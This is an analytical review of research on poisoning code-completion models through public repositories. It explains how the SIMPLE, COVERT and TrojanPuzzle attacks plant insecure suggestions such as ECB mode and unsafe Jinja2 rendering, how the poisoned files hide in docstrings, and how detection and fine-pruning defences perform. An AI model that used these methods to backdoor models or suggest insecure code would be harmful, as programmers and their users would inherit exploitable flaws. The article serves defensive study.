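# Poisoning code-completion models through public repositories: the evidence from "You Autocomplete Me" and TrojanPuzzle

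## How public code can change what a programming assistant suggests

A code-completion model is a language model that suggests the next piece of code based on the code already typed. Programmers see these suggestions in their editor, and GitHub Copilot is the best-known product of this kind. Companies train these models largely on public source code, which anyone with a free account can publish. This allows data poisoning, in which an attacker adds crafted examples to a model's training data to change what the model later outputs. The attacker considered here wants the model to suggest insecure code to strangers.

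The core evidence comes from two papers. In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2021) planted openly insecure examples in training data. In *TROJANPUZZLE*, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2024) hid the insecure code in documentation text and, in one variant, left part of it out. Both attacks depend on a language model's tendency to repeat patterns in its training text.

### Predicting the next token

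A language model processes text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. It assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the tokens so far. To produce a longer completion, the software picks a token, appends it and runs the model again. An editor that shows a list of suggestions ranks them by probability.

Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the token which really came next in each training file gets a higher probability. For a file with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, training tries to make this sum small:

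$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The formula does not take into account whether the code is correct or safe. If programmers in some situation write one thing 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the probabilities that minimise the sum are also 90% and 10%, so a bad practice gets a probability in line with how often programmers use it.

Bad practice is common in human code. *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (2026) cites a study by Egele and colleagues, which found that 88% of 11,748 Android apps misused at least one cryptographic interface. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Chen, Tworek and colleagues looked for the same faults in Codex, the OpenAI model behind the first Copilot. They prompted Codex models of several sizes to set up encryption and generated about 30,000 samples. Even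 with no attacker involved, the generated code frequently used settings that cryptographers agree nobody should use, and larger models were not reliably better across a roughly tenfold range of sizes.

Newer models still suggest insecure code. Lu, Spero and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes*, asked two models for Java programs that use security functions. Among the programs that compiled and used the required function, they found misuse in 58.5% of those from Llama-3.3-70B and 36.6% of those from GPT-5.5. A plain instruction to write secure code cut GPT-5.5's rate by 18.9 percentage points. They ran GPT-5.5 with its reasoning switched off and judged its first draft, so an assistant that tests and revises its own code may well do better. They did not trace the faults to particular training files, and they think task descriptions that leave security requirements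 unstated explain part of the result. Poisoning studies therefore need to measure how often a model suggests insecure code without poisoning, since a poisoned model might have made the same suggestion anyway.

### Where the training code comes from

Developers usually train a model in stages. Pre-training is the long first stage, on a very large and general collection of text or code. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset. To make Codex, OpenAI took GPT models pre-trained on ordinary text and fine-tuned them on Python code.

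A fine-tuning dataset can still be large. In May 2020, Chen and colleagues collected 179 GB of Python files from 54 million public GitHub repositories and kept 159 GB after filtering. The dataset was so large that starting from a pre-trained model sped up training but did not improve the final result. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own code would use far less data.

The filters are the only barrier in that description between a published file and the model. They removed files that looked auto-generated, had very long lines or contained few letters or digits. These rules all concern a file's form, so a tidy file containing an insecure call passes them. Chen and colleagues warned that an attacker could insert training examples that cause insecure suggestions, citing Schuster and his co-authors, and wrote that both training stages "should generally be thought of as untrusted".

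### The running example: choosing an AES mode

Suppose a developer wants to encrypt a message in Python. AES, the standard cipher for the job, encrypts exactly 16 bytes at a time. Anything longer needs a mode of operation, a rule for applying the cipher to one block after another. The developer types:

```python
cipher = AES.new(key, AES.
```

and has to name a mode. In PyCryptodome's *Classic modes of operation for symmetric block ciphers*, the documentation of a widely used Python library, the first argument is the key and the second selects the mode. At this point the editor offers `MODE_CBC`, `MODE_ECB` and a few others.

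ECB (electronic codebook) is the simplest mode. It encrypts each block of the message separately with the same key, so that ciphertext block $C_i = E_K(P_i)$, where $P_i$ is the plaintext block and $E_K$ is AES with key $K$. Equal plaintext blocks therefore produce equal ciphertext blocks. If a hospital file holds one 16-byte block per patient, reading either "positive" or "negative" and padded to length, the encrypted file contains only two different blocks. An outsider without the key can see which patients share a result, and an outsider who knows one patient's result can work out all the others.

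CBC (cipher block chaining) avoids this by mixing each plaintext block with the previous ciphertext block before encrypting it: $C_i = E_K(P_i \oplus C_{i-1})$. Here $\oplus$ is XOR, which combines two blocks bit by bit, and $C_0$ is a random block called the initialization vector. Identical results for two patients now encrypt to blocks that look unrelated.

NIST's *Announcement of Proposal to Revise Special Publication 800-38A*, a March 2022 notice from the US standards agency, classes the use of ECB for confidential data as a severe vulnerability. A later NIST draft, *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths* (2024), proposes to retire ECB for that use. CBC is safer than ECB here, but it is not the best choice available, because someone who intercepts a CBC message can alter it so that the decrypted text changes in predictable ways. This is one reason protocols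 have moved to modes that also authenticate the data.

The model usually suggested CBC because programmers had usually written it. At one such call, an unpoisoned GPT-2 model that Schuster and colleagues had trained on public Python code gave CBC 91.7%, ECB 3.8% and another mode, CTR, 2.6%. It gave 0.7% to `block_size`, which is an attribute of the AES module, not a mode. ECB had been the default mode in PyCrypto, the older library that PyCryptodome replaced. *Compatibility with PyCrypto* explains that PyCryptodome dropped this default, so a programmer who wants ECB now has to write `AES.MODE_ECB`.

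### Shifting the probabilities

The trigger is the code context in which the attacker wants the insecure suggestion to appear, here the unfinished `AES.new` call. The payload is the insecure code the attacker wants suggested, here `MODE_ECB`. "You Autocomplete Me" calls the payload the "bait".

If a training set contains 100 comparable calls, of which 92 use CBC, 4 use ECB and 4 use something else, a model that matches those frequencies ranks CBC first, at 92%. Suppose an attacker then publishes files containing another 100 calls, all using ECB, and the model's developer collects them. Now 104 of the 200 calls use ECB, and a model that matches the new frequencies ranks ECB first, at 52% against 46% for CBC, even though all the original CBC examples are still in the training set.

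The size of the whole training set has little effect on a particular prediction. The set may hold millions of files, but only those with a similar call influence that prediction, and there can be few of them. Poisoned files can therefore be a tiny share of the data and still make up most of the model's training examples on one narrow subject. In the training corpus that Schuster and colleagues assembled from 2,800 popular repositories, only about 2% of the repositories, fewer than 60, contained code that selected an AES mode.

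The arithmetic can only suggest why poisoning might work, because real models do not keep a table of counts. A neural network uses the same weights in every context, and its suggestions depend on everything nearby, including imports, comments and variable names. Experiments are needed to find out how many poisoned files it takes to change a real model's suggestions.

Because the model's suggestions depend on the surrounding code, an attacker can try to affect only the files of one repository, developer or company. This is called a targeted attack. For example, the crafted files can pair ECB with a comment that appears only in one company's code, and pair a safe mode with code that lacks the comment. A model trained on both kinds of file can learn to suggest ECB only to that company. The trigger is then the `AES.new` call together with the comment.

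In model poisoning, unlike data poisoning, the attacker changes the trained model directly and therefore needs access to its weights or training process. According to the slides for Schuster and colleagues' conference talk, any contributor to open-source repositories can attempt data poisoning, while model poisoning takes a rogue employee, a contractor who does the training, or someone who has compromised a machine-learning library. They tested both attacks and found model poisoning more effective, but its success rate doesn't show what a stranger with a GitHub account can achieve.

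### An attacker who never touches the prompt

Many attacks on machine-learning systems alter the input when the model is used. An attacker might change a few pixels of a photograph so that a classifier mislabels it (an adversarial example), or hide instructions in a web page that an assistant will read (a prompt injection). In a classic backdoor attack, the attacker first poisons the training data so that the model reacts to a secret mark, then puts that mark into an input.

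The victim's own code serves as the prompt, and the victim may write it a year after the attacker published the poisoned code. Schuster and colleagues note in their slides that the attacker has no control over the victim's code and no access to the model or its inputs after deployment.

The trigger must already occur in the victim's code, because nobody would type a nonsense string the attacker invented. An untargeted attack can use a call that thousands of programmers make. The requirement is harder to meet in a targeted attack, because the attacker has to find a feature of the target's existing files, such as a licence header or the import of a core module, and hope that it also appears in future files.

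Once the poisoned model is in use, the attacker has nothing left to do, and every developer who types the trigger may get the payload as a suggestion. The payload can do harm only if the developer accepts it. The slides address that step only by analogy, citing research in which programmers took insecure code from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site. The analogy is reasonable, but accepting a completion is different from copying an answer, and neither poisoning experiment involved showing suggestions to working programmers.

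### Static analysis, before training and after

Static analysis automatically inspects code for known faults without running it. A typical tool parses a program into its grammatical structure and checks that structure against a list of rules. A rule for the running example would flag every call to `AES.new` whose second argument is `AES.MODE_ECB`. Such a tool can be used against poisoning in two places.

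The developer of a model can scan the training data and discard files that break a rule. This would remove poisoned files that contain the ECB call in plain code, along with any files that use ECB without malicious intent. But a tool built to find faults in executable code ignores comments and documentation, while a language model can learn from every token in the file. An attacker can therefore evade the scan by hiding the payload in documentation.

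The programmer, or the programmer's company, can instead scan the model's suggestions. The same rule catches an ECB call whether an attacker planted it or the model picked it up from old code. Lu and colleagues recommend keeping such checks, together with manual review, even for models given relevant security guidance.

Coverage is the weak point in both places. *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* notes that general-purpose analysers such as CodeQL and Semgrep lack rules specific to cryptographic misuse, and that the specialised tools mostly serve Java. A named constant like `MODE_ECB` is about the easiest thing to write a rule for. Aghakhani and colleagues also point out that the payload need not be a fault. A cloud company could poison a model to recommend the company's own libraries over a rival's, and no list of security faults would cover that.

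### Timeline

The research began before Copilot made the subject urgent. "You Autocomplete Me" appeared after OpenAI had collected the Codex training data and eleven months before GitHub (2021) introduced Copilot as a technical preview.

- July 2020: Schuster and his co-authors post *You Autocomplete Me* online.
- June 2021: GitHub introduces Copilot, which runs on Codex.
- August 2021: Schuster and his co-authors present their paper at the USENIX Security Symposium.
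- January 2023: Aghakhani and his co-authors post the first version of *TROJANPUZZLE*.
- January 2024: they post a revised version.
- May 2024: they present it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in San Francisco.

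## Planting insecure examples in plain code: "You Autocomplete Me"

The files that Schuster and colleagues planted contain the insecure call as ordinary Python, which anyone who opens them can read. The attacker chooses a payload, finds code that can serve as a trigger, and picks features that identify the target, if there is one. The attacker then builds the example files and adds them to a repository that a model's developer will collect.

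### Payloads, triggers and good examples

ECB mode, which reveals repeated blocks, is one of three payloads in the paper. Another is SSLv3, an obsolete version of the protocol that secures web connections. An attacker between two machines can exploit it to steal login credentials. In Python, `PROTOCOL_SSLv3` is easy to mistake for the secure option because it looks almost identical to `PROTOCOL_SSLv23`, the most common choice in public code. Despite its name, `PROTOCOL_SSLv23` excludes SSLv3 and uses the newer TLS versions.

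The remaining payload concerns passwords. Software that turns a password into an encryption key runs a hash function many times to slow down an attacker's guesses. The paper takes 1,000 iterations as the minimum, and the payload is a much lower number. In their conference slides, Schuster and colleagues show a poisoned model suggesting just one iteration.

Programmers already make all three mistakes, so the suggestions don't look out of place. The researchers also took the triggers from existing code, searching a corpus for lines that select an encryption mode, name an SSL version or call the key-derivation function. They copied such lines into other files and replaced the programmer's choice with the payload. These "bad examples" have to parse as valid Python but need not work, because nobody runs training data. For ECB and SSLv3, the researchers usually added files that use other parts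 of the same module, so that the model would not suggest `MODE_ECB` every time someone typed `AES.`.

A targeted attack also needs a feature that marks the target's files. The method takes names and short stretches of code from the first 15% of each file, since the model uses only the code before the cursor. It discards anything that also appears in a sample of other people's files, then repeatedly picks the feature that covers the most remaining target files. For vj4, a platform for programming contests, importing a module called `vj4` or `vj4.util` was enough to mark the files. Some projects are harder to mark. Three features covered more than half the files in about 60% of the repositories examined when comments were allowed as features, and in about 50% when they were not.

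In a targeted attack, each bad example contains one of these features, while the "good examples" leave it out and pair the trigger with a secure choice. Without the good examples, every planted AES call would use ECB, and the model could fit the planted files by making ECB more likely everywhere.

### Models, data and test files

The researchers used the 3,400 top-starred Python repositories with usable files from a 2020 archive of GitHub, with 2,800 for training, 300 for validation and 300 for testing. They attacked two models, GPT-2 and Pythia. GPT-2, a transformer with over 100 million parameters, processes code as plain text, including comments. Pythia, an older design that Microsoft had deployed in its IntelliCode extension, processes a program's syntax tree, without comments, and predicts only attributes, the names that follow a dot. It cannot suggest an iteration count, so that payload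 applies only to GPT-2. Each model took 12 to 15 hours to train on one graphics card.

Most attacks used 800 bad examples, plus 800 of each other kind of file the attack needed. Targeted data poisoning of GPT-2 took 3,000 bad and 3,000 good examples, with the identifying feature repeated eleven times in each bad file.

The researchers tested the models on many synthetic files. For the untargeted attacks, they sampled 1,500 files from the test repositories, inserted a trigger line at a random place in each and asked the model to complete the line. For ECB and SSLv3, a static analyser limited the suggestions to attributes of the right module, and the software rescaled their probabilities to add up to 100%.

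The random placement is a weakness because it puts an AES call in the middle of code that may have nothing to do with encryption. The researchers built the poisoned files the same way. A real call usually has key handling around it and perhaps an earlier choice of mode, and that context could make the model more likely to suggest CBC. The paper notes that once a user has chosen a mode, the model tends to suggest it again later in the file. The researchers tested model poisoning on real calls, but tested data poisoning only on the synthetic files.

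### Untargeted data poisoning

For the untargeted test, "You Autocomplete Me" adds the poisoned files for all the payloads to the corpus together and trains each model on it. The main measure is the top-1 rate, the share of test cases in which the payload is the model's first suggestion. In GPT-2, it rose from 0% to 100% for ECB, from 2.2% to 90.5% for SSLv3, and from 0.6% to 77.4% for the low iteration count.

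GPT-2 gave ECB an average probability of 88.2% and SSLv3 60.9%, but the low iteration count only 24.5%. The low count still usually ranked first, because the candidates included every number in the model's vocabulary.

Pythia was harder to poison. SSLv3 went from 0% to 39.5%, and ECB stayed at 0%, though ECB appeared among Pythia's top five suggestions in 91.8% of cases, up from 72.8%. The top-five figures are of little use for GPT-2, because the clean model already listed ECB in every case and the other two payloads in more than 90%.

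Model poisoning, which here meant fine-tuning the finished model on the same files, gave GPT-2 top-1 rates of 100%, 93.0% and 100% for the three payloads. Pythia reached 92.7% for SSLv3 and 0.1% for ECB. So in an untargeted attack on GPT-2, an attacker who could only publish code did nearly as well on two of the payloads as one with access to the weights.

Data poisoning barely changed overall accuracy. The clean GPT-2 model had the programmer's actual choice among its top five suggestions 92.7% of the time, and the poisoned ones scored between 92.6% and 92.9%, so a developer who checked only this benchmark would not notice the attack. Accuracy did fall close to the trigger. On other attributes of the two attacked modules, average top-1 accuracy fell from 60% to 50% for AES and from 41% to 29% for SSL. In the targeted ECB attack on GPT-2, it fell from 21% to 0%.

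### Does targeting work?

The paper's most striking targeting results come from model poisoning of GPT-2 aimed at three real projects. One is basicRAT, a remote-control tool written for research, whose files begin with an unusual pattern of an encoding line, blank lines and an empty comment. The researchers estimate that, outside the project, this pattern would match about two files that select an AES mode per 100,000 repositories. The attack raised the model's probability for ECB at basicRAT's AES call from 3.8% to 100%. ECB also reached 100% in NetEase, a music downloader, and SSLv3 rose from 6.0% to 98.2% in Remi, a library for building interfaces.

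The researchers checked whether the attack affected other people's code by comparing suggestions in eight files outside the targeted projects, four that choose an encryption mode and four that choose an SSL version. The payload's average probability fell in both groups, which is encouraging for the attacker, but four files per group are too few to rule out an effect that appears in, say, one file in ten.

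The larger synthetic test is more informative. The table shows how often the payload was the model's top suggestion after a targeted attack. Before poisoning, these rates were all below 4%.

| Model and payload | Data poisoning, target's files | Data poisoning, other files | Model poisoning, target's files | Model poisoning, other files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ECB | 49.5% | 22.0% | 73.6% | 0.3% |
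| GPT-2, SSLv3 | 46.3% | 25.0% | 69.6% | 0.8% |
| GPT-2, few iterations | 37.7% | 25.4% | 71.5% | 0.1% |
| Pythia, ECB | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.3% | 0.8% |
| Pythia, SSLv3 | 96.7% | 11.7% | 58.2% | 3.3% |

Targeting clearly works with model poisoning, but only partly with data poisoning of GPT-2. GPT-2 suggested the payload first in the target's files 1.5 to just over 2 times as often as in other files, where it still did so roughly a quarter of the time. For the iteration count, the payload's average probability was almost the same inside the target (39.8%) and outside it (36.8%). An attacker trying to stay unnoticed by hitting only one company would have failed. The exception is Pythia with SSLv3, at 96.7% inside the target and 11.7% outside it.

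Even these figures probably overstate how well the method works. The researchers chose repositories that a few features could identify, and they tested only files that contained one of those features. They also extracted the features from the same files they tested on, whereas a real attacker would have only an older version of the project. Each data-poisoning rate for targeted files is based on only three repositories.

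### Finding the poisoned files

The simplest sign of a poisoned repository is its size. A set of 800 poisoned files averages about 180,000 lines, and only 1.5% of repositories have more files or bigger ones. But a developer can't simply discard repositories above 180,000 lines, because they supplied about 42% of the code in the training corpus. An attacker could also spread the files over several repositories.

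The researchers then tested two methods for detecting poison from a model's internal activity. Before a network produces an answer, it computes a long list of numbers, called its internal representation of the input. *Activation clustering*, introduced in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018), assumes that a model processes poisoned inputs differently from clean ones on the way to its answer. The defender trains a model on the suspect data, records the representation of each example, compresses it to a few dimensions and splits the examples into two clusters, one of which should contain the poison.

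*Spectral signatures* give every example an outlier score. If $R(x_i)$ is the representation of example $x_i$ and $\bar{R}$ is the average over all examples, the score is

$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \bar{R}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

where $v$ is the direction in which the representations vary most. If the poisoned examples share something unusual, they should lie far out along $v$, and the defender removes those with the highest scores. Tran, Li and Madry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, often removed every corrupted example this way from the data of image classifiers.

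On code, both methods flagged far too many clean inputs. Activation clustering flagged between 33.6% and 87.5% of them, and spectral signatures between 17.8% and 89.8%. For the untargeted ECB attack on GPT-2, activation clustering caught 86.0% of the poisoned inputs but also flagged 81.0% of the clean ones, barely better than picking at random. Spectral signatures did worse than random on the same attack, catching 80.0% of the poisoned inputs and flagging 83.2% of the clean ones. Both methods did this poorly even though Schuster and colleagues let the defender use examples from the attacker's own poisoning set.

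"You Autocomplete Me" sums up activation clustering and spectral signatures as discarding much of the legitimate corpus while keeping many poisoned files. But on Pythia, activation clustering caught practically all the poisoned files in every test, and spectral signatures caught 98% to 100% of the SSLv3 ones while flagging about a fifth of the clean files. A developer with code to spare might accept losing that many clean files.

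Later work mostly supports the negative result, but the 2021 test may understate what spectral signatures can do, because it used a single direction $v$ and the threshold suggested for images. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) found that the usual settings were not the best ones in two thirds of the attack scenarios they tried. In one scenario, the attack succeeded every time after a defence with the usual settings and 4.29% of the time after a defence with better ones. However, they studied attackers who insert a marker into the model's input, which gives the method something distinctive to find.

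Improta (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, tested a case closer to the bad examples here, in which insecure code replaces secure code and nothing else marks the file. Even with 20% of the data poisoned, the best F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect) was 0.34 for spectral signatures and 0.40 for activation clustering. Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger (2024), in *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions*, at first got better results with spectral signatures. Discarding 2% of the data removed more than half of the poisoned files in most attacks. They suspected that the method was only detecting near-identical copies. When they built the poison without such copies, discarding 2% of the data removed about 1.6% of the poison.

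The 2021 experiments do not test the most obvious defence, searching the training files for the payload. Schuster and colleagues say only that a defender who knows the payload or the trigger can look for files with many references to it. Rubel and colleagues later tried this with the static analysis tool Semgrep. On a set with 2,800 files poisoned in plain code, a one-line rule against `MODE_ECB` flagged 2,380 files. Like ECB mode, the other two payloads from 2021 are well-known faults.

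### Fine-pruning

A developer can also try to repair the model after training. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) introduced fine-pruning in work on image and speech recognition. A poisoned network often stores the attacker's behaviour in units that are nearly inactive on normal inputs, so the defender runs clean data through the network, removes the least active units, and fine-tunes the rest on clean data. Pruning alone is not enough, because an attacker who controls training can move the malicious behaviour into units that normal inputs also use. Fine-tuning is meant to counter this, and it also restores some of the accuracy lost in pruning.

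Schuster and colleagues removed 80% of the units in the last-layer representation and fine-tuned the model on held-out clean code. They report results for ECB and SSLv3 only. In GPT-2, the top-1 rate after untargeted data poisoning dropped from 100% to 0% for ECB and from 90.5% to 0.1% for SSLv3. The rates for both targeted attacks dropped to 0%. ECB was still among the top five suggestions in 93.6% of cases after the untargeted attack, but this doesn't show that the attack survived, because ECB was there in every case before poisoning. The defense worked less well on Pythia, where the targeted SSLv3 attack still put the payload first in 33.3% of the target's files, down from 96.7%.

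The researchers object that the defense reduces top-five accuracy by up to 2.3 percentage points for GPT-2 and about 7 points for Pythia, which they call significant for a code-completion model. Their own results, however, include a 2.5-point drop for GPT-2, from 92.8% to 90.3%. Whether a company would accept a two-point loss to remove a known attack is a commercial question, and a company that only suspected poisoning might well decline.

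The loss in general performance may also depend on how the defender prunes and fine-tunes the model. Rubel and colleagues pruned only 4% or 8% of the units of a newer model, CodeGen, and fine-tuned it on 3 GB of clean code. Most of their attacks then succeeded only about as often with the trigger as without it, and general performance did not drop. But the original fine-tuning had used the same amount of code, and a developer with 3 GB of trusted code could have trained on it in the first place.

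In the 2021 abstract, Schuster and colleagues call existing defences "largely ineffective". That is fair for the two detection methods on GPT-2 but too harsh for fine-pruning, which removed nearly all of the attack on the same model. Their slides are closer to the evidence. In them, they call fine-pruning "effective against most attacks" but say it reduces accuracy, and they conclude that stopping a specific attack requires code-quality checks designed for that particular kind of fault.

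## Hiding the insecure code: COVERT and TrojanPuzzle

The poisoned files of the 2021 attack contain the insecure call as ordinary code, so a scanner can find them. Aghakhani and colleagues rebuilt that attack under the name SIMPLE, and they note that Semgrep already has a rule for the insecure call in their main example. A developer could run that rule and discard every file it flags. They designed COVERT and TROJANPUZZLE to get the same pattern past such a scan and into the model.

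### Moving the example into documentation

The main example in TrojanPuzzle is a web page built with Flask, a Python framework. A function receives a visitor's request, fills a page template with values such as the visitor's name, and returns the page. Most programmers use Flask's `render_template` for this, which by default neutralises any HTML in those values. A programmer can also load the template file and call `render` in Jinja2, the template engine underneath Flask, which produces a page that looks the same but lacks this protection. A visitor can then submit a script instead of a name, and the script may run in other people's browsers and steal their cookies. This fault is called cross-site scripting, and the direct Jinja2 call is the payload.

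To build a SIMPLE file, the attacker takes a real file that uses `render_template` and swaps in the payload. COVERT makes the same swap but puts the body of the function into a docstring, the text that describes what a Python function does. Semgrep doesn't check docstrings for faults, but the model still trains on them.

COVERT works only if the model applies a pattern learned from docstrings to real code. Aghakhani and colleagues expect that if the attacker moves only the payload into docstrings, the model will learn to suggest it only there, so COVERT moves the surrounding code too.

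However, the complete payload is still in the file, so a defender who searches the raw text for the Jinja2 call, including in documentation, will find every copy.

### Leaving out a word

TROJANPUZZLE leaves one word out of the payload, in this example `render`. The attacker makes several copies of each poisoned file and puts a different random word where `render` should be, so none of the copies contains the insecure call. Each copy's random word also appears earlier in the file, at a fixed place in the trigger. One copy might have "shift" in both places, and the next "befo".

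In every copy, the later word repeats the earlier one. Transformers can learn this rule because attention lets them use any earlier token in the prompt to predict the next. When a developer later writes a Flask function that happens to have `render` in the earlier position, the poisoned model copies the word into the gap and suggests the whole insecure call, even though that call never appeared in the poisoned files.

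This makes the attack harder to target, because TROJANPUZZLE needs a trigger that contains a particular word from the payload, while SIMPLE and COVERT can use any feature of the victim's files. TROJANPUZZLE also leaves part of the payload visible. Aghakhani and colleagues concede that a defender who knows the payload can search for that part, which here is the call that loads a Jinja2 template.

### The 2024 experiment

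The researchers tested models from Salesforce's CodeGen family, which had already been trained on ordinary text and six programming languages. They fine-tuned versions with 350 million and 2.7 billion parameters on 80,000 Python files, of which 160 (0.2%) were poisoned. They poisoned only the fine-tuning data, so the results don't directly show the effect of poisoning the much larger pre-training data.

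Besides cross-site scripting, they attacked three other weaknesses:

- Path traversal: a visitor can request files outside the folder that the site means to share.
- Unsafe deserialization: loading a malicious configuration file can run the attacker's code.
- SQL injection: a visitor's input becomes part of a database command.

TrojanPuzzle tests each weakness on 40 real files that the model had not seen, cut off just before the security-relevant call. This is a better test than most of those in "You Autocomplete Me" (2021), which inserted the trigger line at a random place in unrelated code. The payloads are also longer, because the model has to produce a whole call, while the 2021 attacks changed only one attribute or number.

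The main measure is attack@k, the share of test prompts for which at least one of k sampled suggestions contains the payload. The table gives attack@10, averaged over the four weaknesses and over one, two and three passes through the training data.

| Attack | 350 million parameters | 2.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SIMPLE | 41.88% | 35.42% |
| COVERT | 41.25% | 34.58% |
| TROJANPUZZLE | 20.42% | 18.54% |

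Moving the payload into documentation barely reduced the attack's success rate on average, while leaving a word out of the payload cut it by about half. All three attacks did somewhat worse on the larger model. The first version of the paper suggested the opposite, but its tests of the larger model covered only path traversal.

Poisoning did not visibly damage the models. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts unseen code, so lower is better. After one pass of fine-tuning, perplexity was 4.21 for a small model trained on clean files and between 4.15 and 4.23 for the poisoned models.

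### What attack@10 overstates

A programmer usually sees one suggestion or a short list, whereas attack@10 counts a success if the payload turns up anywhere in ten. If each suggestion independently has a probability $p$ of containing the payload, the chance of at least one in ten is

$$1 - (1 - p)^{10}$$

If $p$ is only 5%, that is 40%. Real suggestions for the same prompt are not independent, so the gap is usually smaller but still large. In the first version of the paper, after three passes, TROJANPUZZLE's payload appeared at least once for 47.5% of the path-traversal prompts and in 21.5% of the individual suggestions.

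The choice of temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely tokens, raises the figures further. The researchers sampled at three temperatures and kept the highest success rate, but a real product runs at the temperature its maker chose, which may not be the one where the attack works best.

Some of the successes would have happened without any poison. For path traversal, the clean model's attack@10 was 12.5%, although the researchers had written in the first version that their clean models never produced an insecure suggestion. The insecure function in that test, Flask's `send_file`, is common in public code and harmless in many programs, so an unpoisoned model is likely to suggest it occasionally.

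### More clean files and more training

Aghakhani and colleagues then kept the 160 poisoned files and added clean ones, and the attacks' success barely fell. The poisoned share was 0.1% in a set of 160,000 files and 0.07% in a set of 240,000, a size they tried only for path traversal on the small model.

The reason may be that few of the added files were relevant to the trigger. For the first version, the researchers searched about two fifths of their corpus, roughly 246,000 files by the proportions they give, and found 88 that suited the path-traversal test. At that rate, a set of 80,000 files would contain about 30 genuine examples and a set of 240,000 about 90, both fewer than the 160 poisoned files. A far larger training set would contain more genuine examples than poisoned ones, so these runs don't show whether the number of poisoned files or their share matters more.

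The attacks succeeded less often when the researchers continued the path-traversal runs to ten passes. In the first version, TROJANPUZZLE had needed more than one pass to do well, succeeding on 17.5% of prompts after the first and 47.5% after the third. A developer might stop before the third pass, because on the 80,000-file set the clean model's perplexity rose from 4.21 after one pass to 4.63 after three.

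### Fine-pruning with a contaminated clean set

The researchers also tested fine-pruning on the small model after two training passes on the path-traversal task. They report conflicting success rates for this model before pruning. One passage gives 72.5% for SIMPLE, 77.5% for COVERT and 52.5% for TROJANPUZZLE, while another gives 80%, 77.5% and 55%. The second set fits the reductions they report for fine-pruning, so it is the one to use. The largest difference between the two sets amounts to three of the 40 prompts.

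The TrojanPuzzle paper tested a defence that removed the least active 4% or 8% of the 81,920 units examined, then retrained the model for up to ten passes on 10,000 supposedly clean files. The defence reduced the attacks' success when all the files were clean, but failed when ten were poisoned.

That is a serious problem for a developer who takes the "clean" set from the same public sources as the training data. A scan can keep SIMPLE's poisoned files out of the "clean" set, but COVERT and TROJANPUZZLE are designed to pass such scans.

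### How the trigger changed between versions

In the January 2023 version of the paper, the trigger was a comment the attacker had invented, such as an instruction to process the template with the secure method. For TROJANPUZZLE, the comment also contained the missing word. The researchers put this comment in both the poisoned files and the test prompts. They wrote that they had not studied how the missing word would get into a victim's code and assumed that the attacker could get it there.

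Rubel and colleagues object that the attack requires write access to the victim's prompt. If so, it is much less interesting, because the threat from public repositories comes from attackers who never touch the victim's code.

The 2024 version replaces the invented comment with a trigger that occurs in ordinary code, such as any Flask function that answers a request by filling in a template. The missing word must also occur naturally in that context. `render` does, because programmers who use `render_template` normally import it by name at the top of the file. The 2024 poisoned set contains only insecure examples, whereas the 2023 set paired them with secure ones so that the model would suggest the payload only when it saw the comment.

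The revised attack is more realistic, but it could affect anyone who writes that kind of function and no longer targets specific victims. The same prompt also can't be tested without the trigger, so the relevant baseline is how often the clean model suggests insecure code.

### Testing the copying trick with natural triggers

Rubel and colleagues describe a wider class of attacks in which a model learns to turn one word in the trigger into another word in the payload. TROJANPUZZLE is the simplest case, where the two words are the same. They tested it on CodeGen models with triggers that already occur in public code. For path traversal, the trigger was the Apache licence text, which contains the word "file". For weak password hashing, it was a copyright line with the year 2023, which the model's tokenizer splits into "20" and "23". A poisoned model can copy the "20" as a dangerously low iteration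 count.

It is not an exact replication, because they put the altered payload in code rather than in documentation. They trained for one pass and sampled ten suggestions per prompt at a single temperature. The table shows the share of prompts for which the 350-million-parameter model made at least one insecure suggestion.

| Poisoned share of training data | Path traversal, with trigger | Path traversal, without | Weak hashing, with trigger | Weak hashing, without |
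|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 18% | 1% | 3% |
| 0.2% | 35% | 36% | 69% | 3% |
| 1% | 83% | 17% | 90% | 0% |
| 2% | 84% | 15% | 91% | 0% |

At 0.2% poison, the share that Aghakhani and his co-authors used, the path-traversal attack roughly doubled the insecure suggestions whether or not the licence text was present. At the same share, the hashing attack increased them only when the text was present. At 1%, both attacks were targeted in this way. So targeted data poisoning can work considerably better than it did on GPT-2 in 2021, but the amount needed depends heavily on the payload.

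When the researchers put a random word into the path-traversal trigger, the small model copied it into its suggestions for 78% of prompts, and the largest model, with 6 billion parameters, did so for 95%. But copying the right word doesn't always produce the payload. At the 2% share, the hashing attack's success rate fell from 91% on the small model to 5% on the 2-billion-parameter model and 33% on the largest, because the bigger models tended to write out the whole number, 2023, which is above the minimum of 1,000 iterations.

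A third attack, on SQL injection, did not clearly succeed at any share of poison. For the other four weaknesses on their list, Rubel and colleagues could not find a trigger that shared a word with the payload and occurred in a reasonable number of files, so they taught the model to turn one word into a different one. At the 2% share, this harder attack succeeded on 86% to 95% of prompts for path traversal and at most 10% for cross-site scripting.

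The programme committee of the IEEE symposium had raised much the same concern when it accepted the 2024 paper. Its reviewers called TROJANPUZZLE "not universal". They asked for an example with improper input validation, a very broad class of fault, but the authors could not provide one. The reviewers also thought the limited success rate made the attack less practical.

In their reply, Aghakhani and colleagues accept that the missing word must come from the victim's code and that the attack therefore can't produce every fault. They say they left out the example for a different reason, which is that they had found no real code in which that fault could arise and did not want to test on a textbook snippet. They agree with the reviewers about the success rate and expect stronger attacks of the same kind to follow. The results from Rubel and his co-authors support both the concern and the prediction.

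### A re-test, and scanning the output

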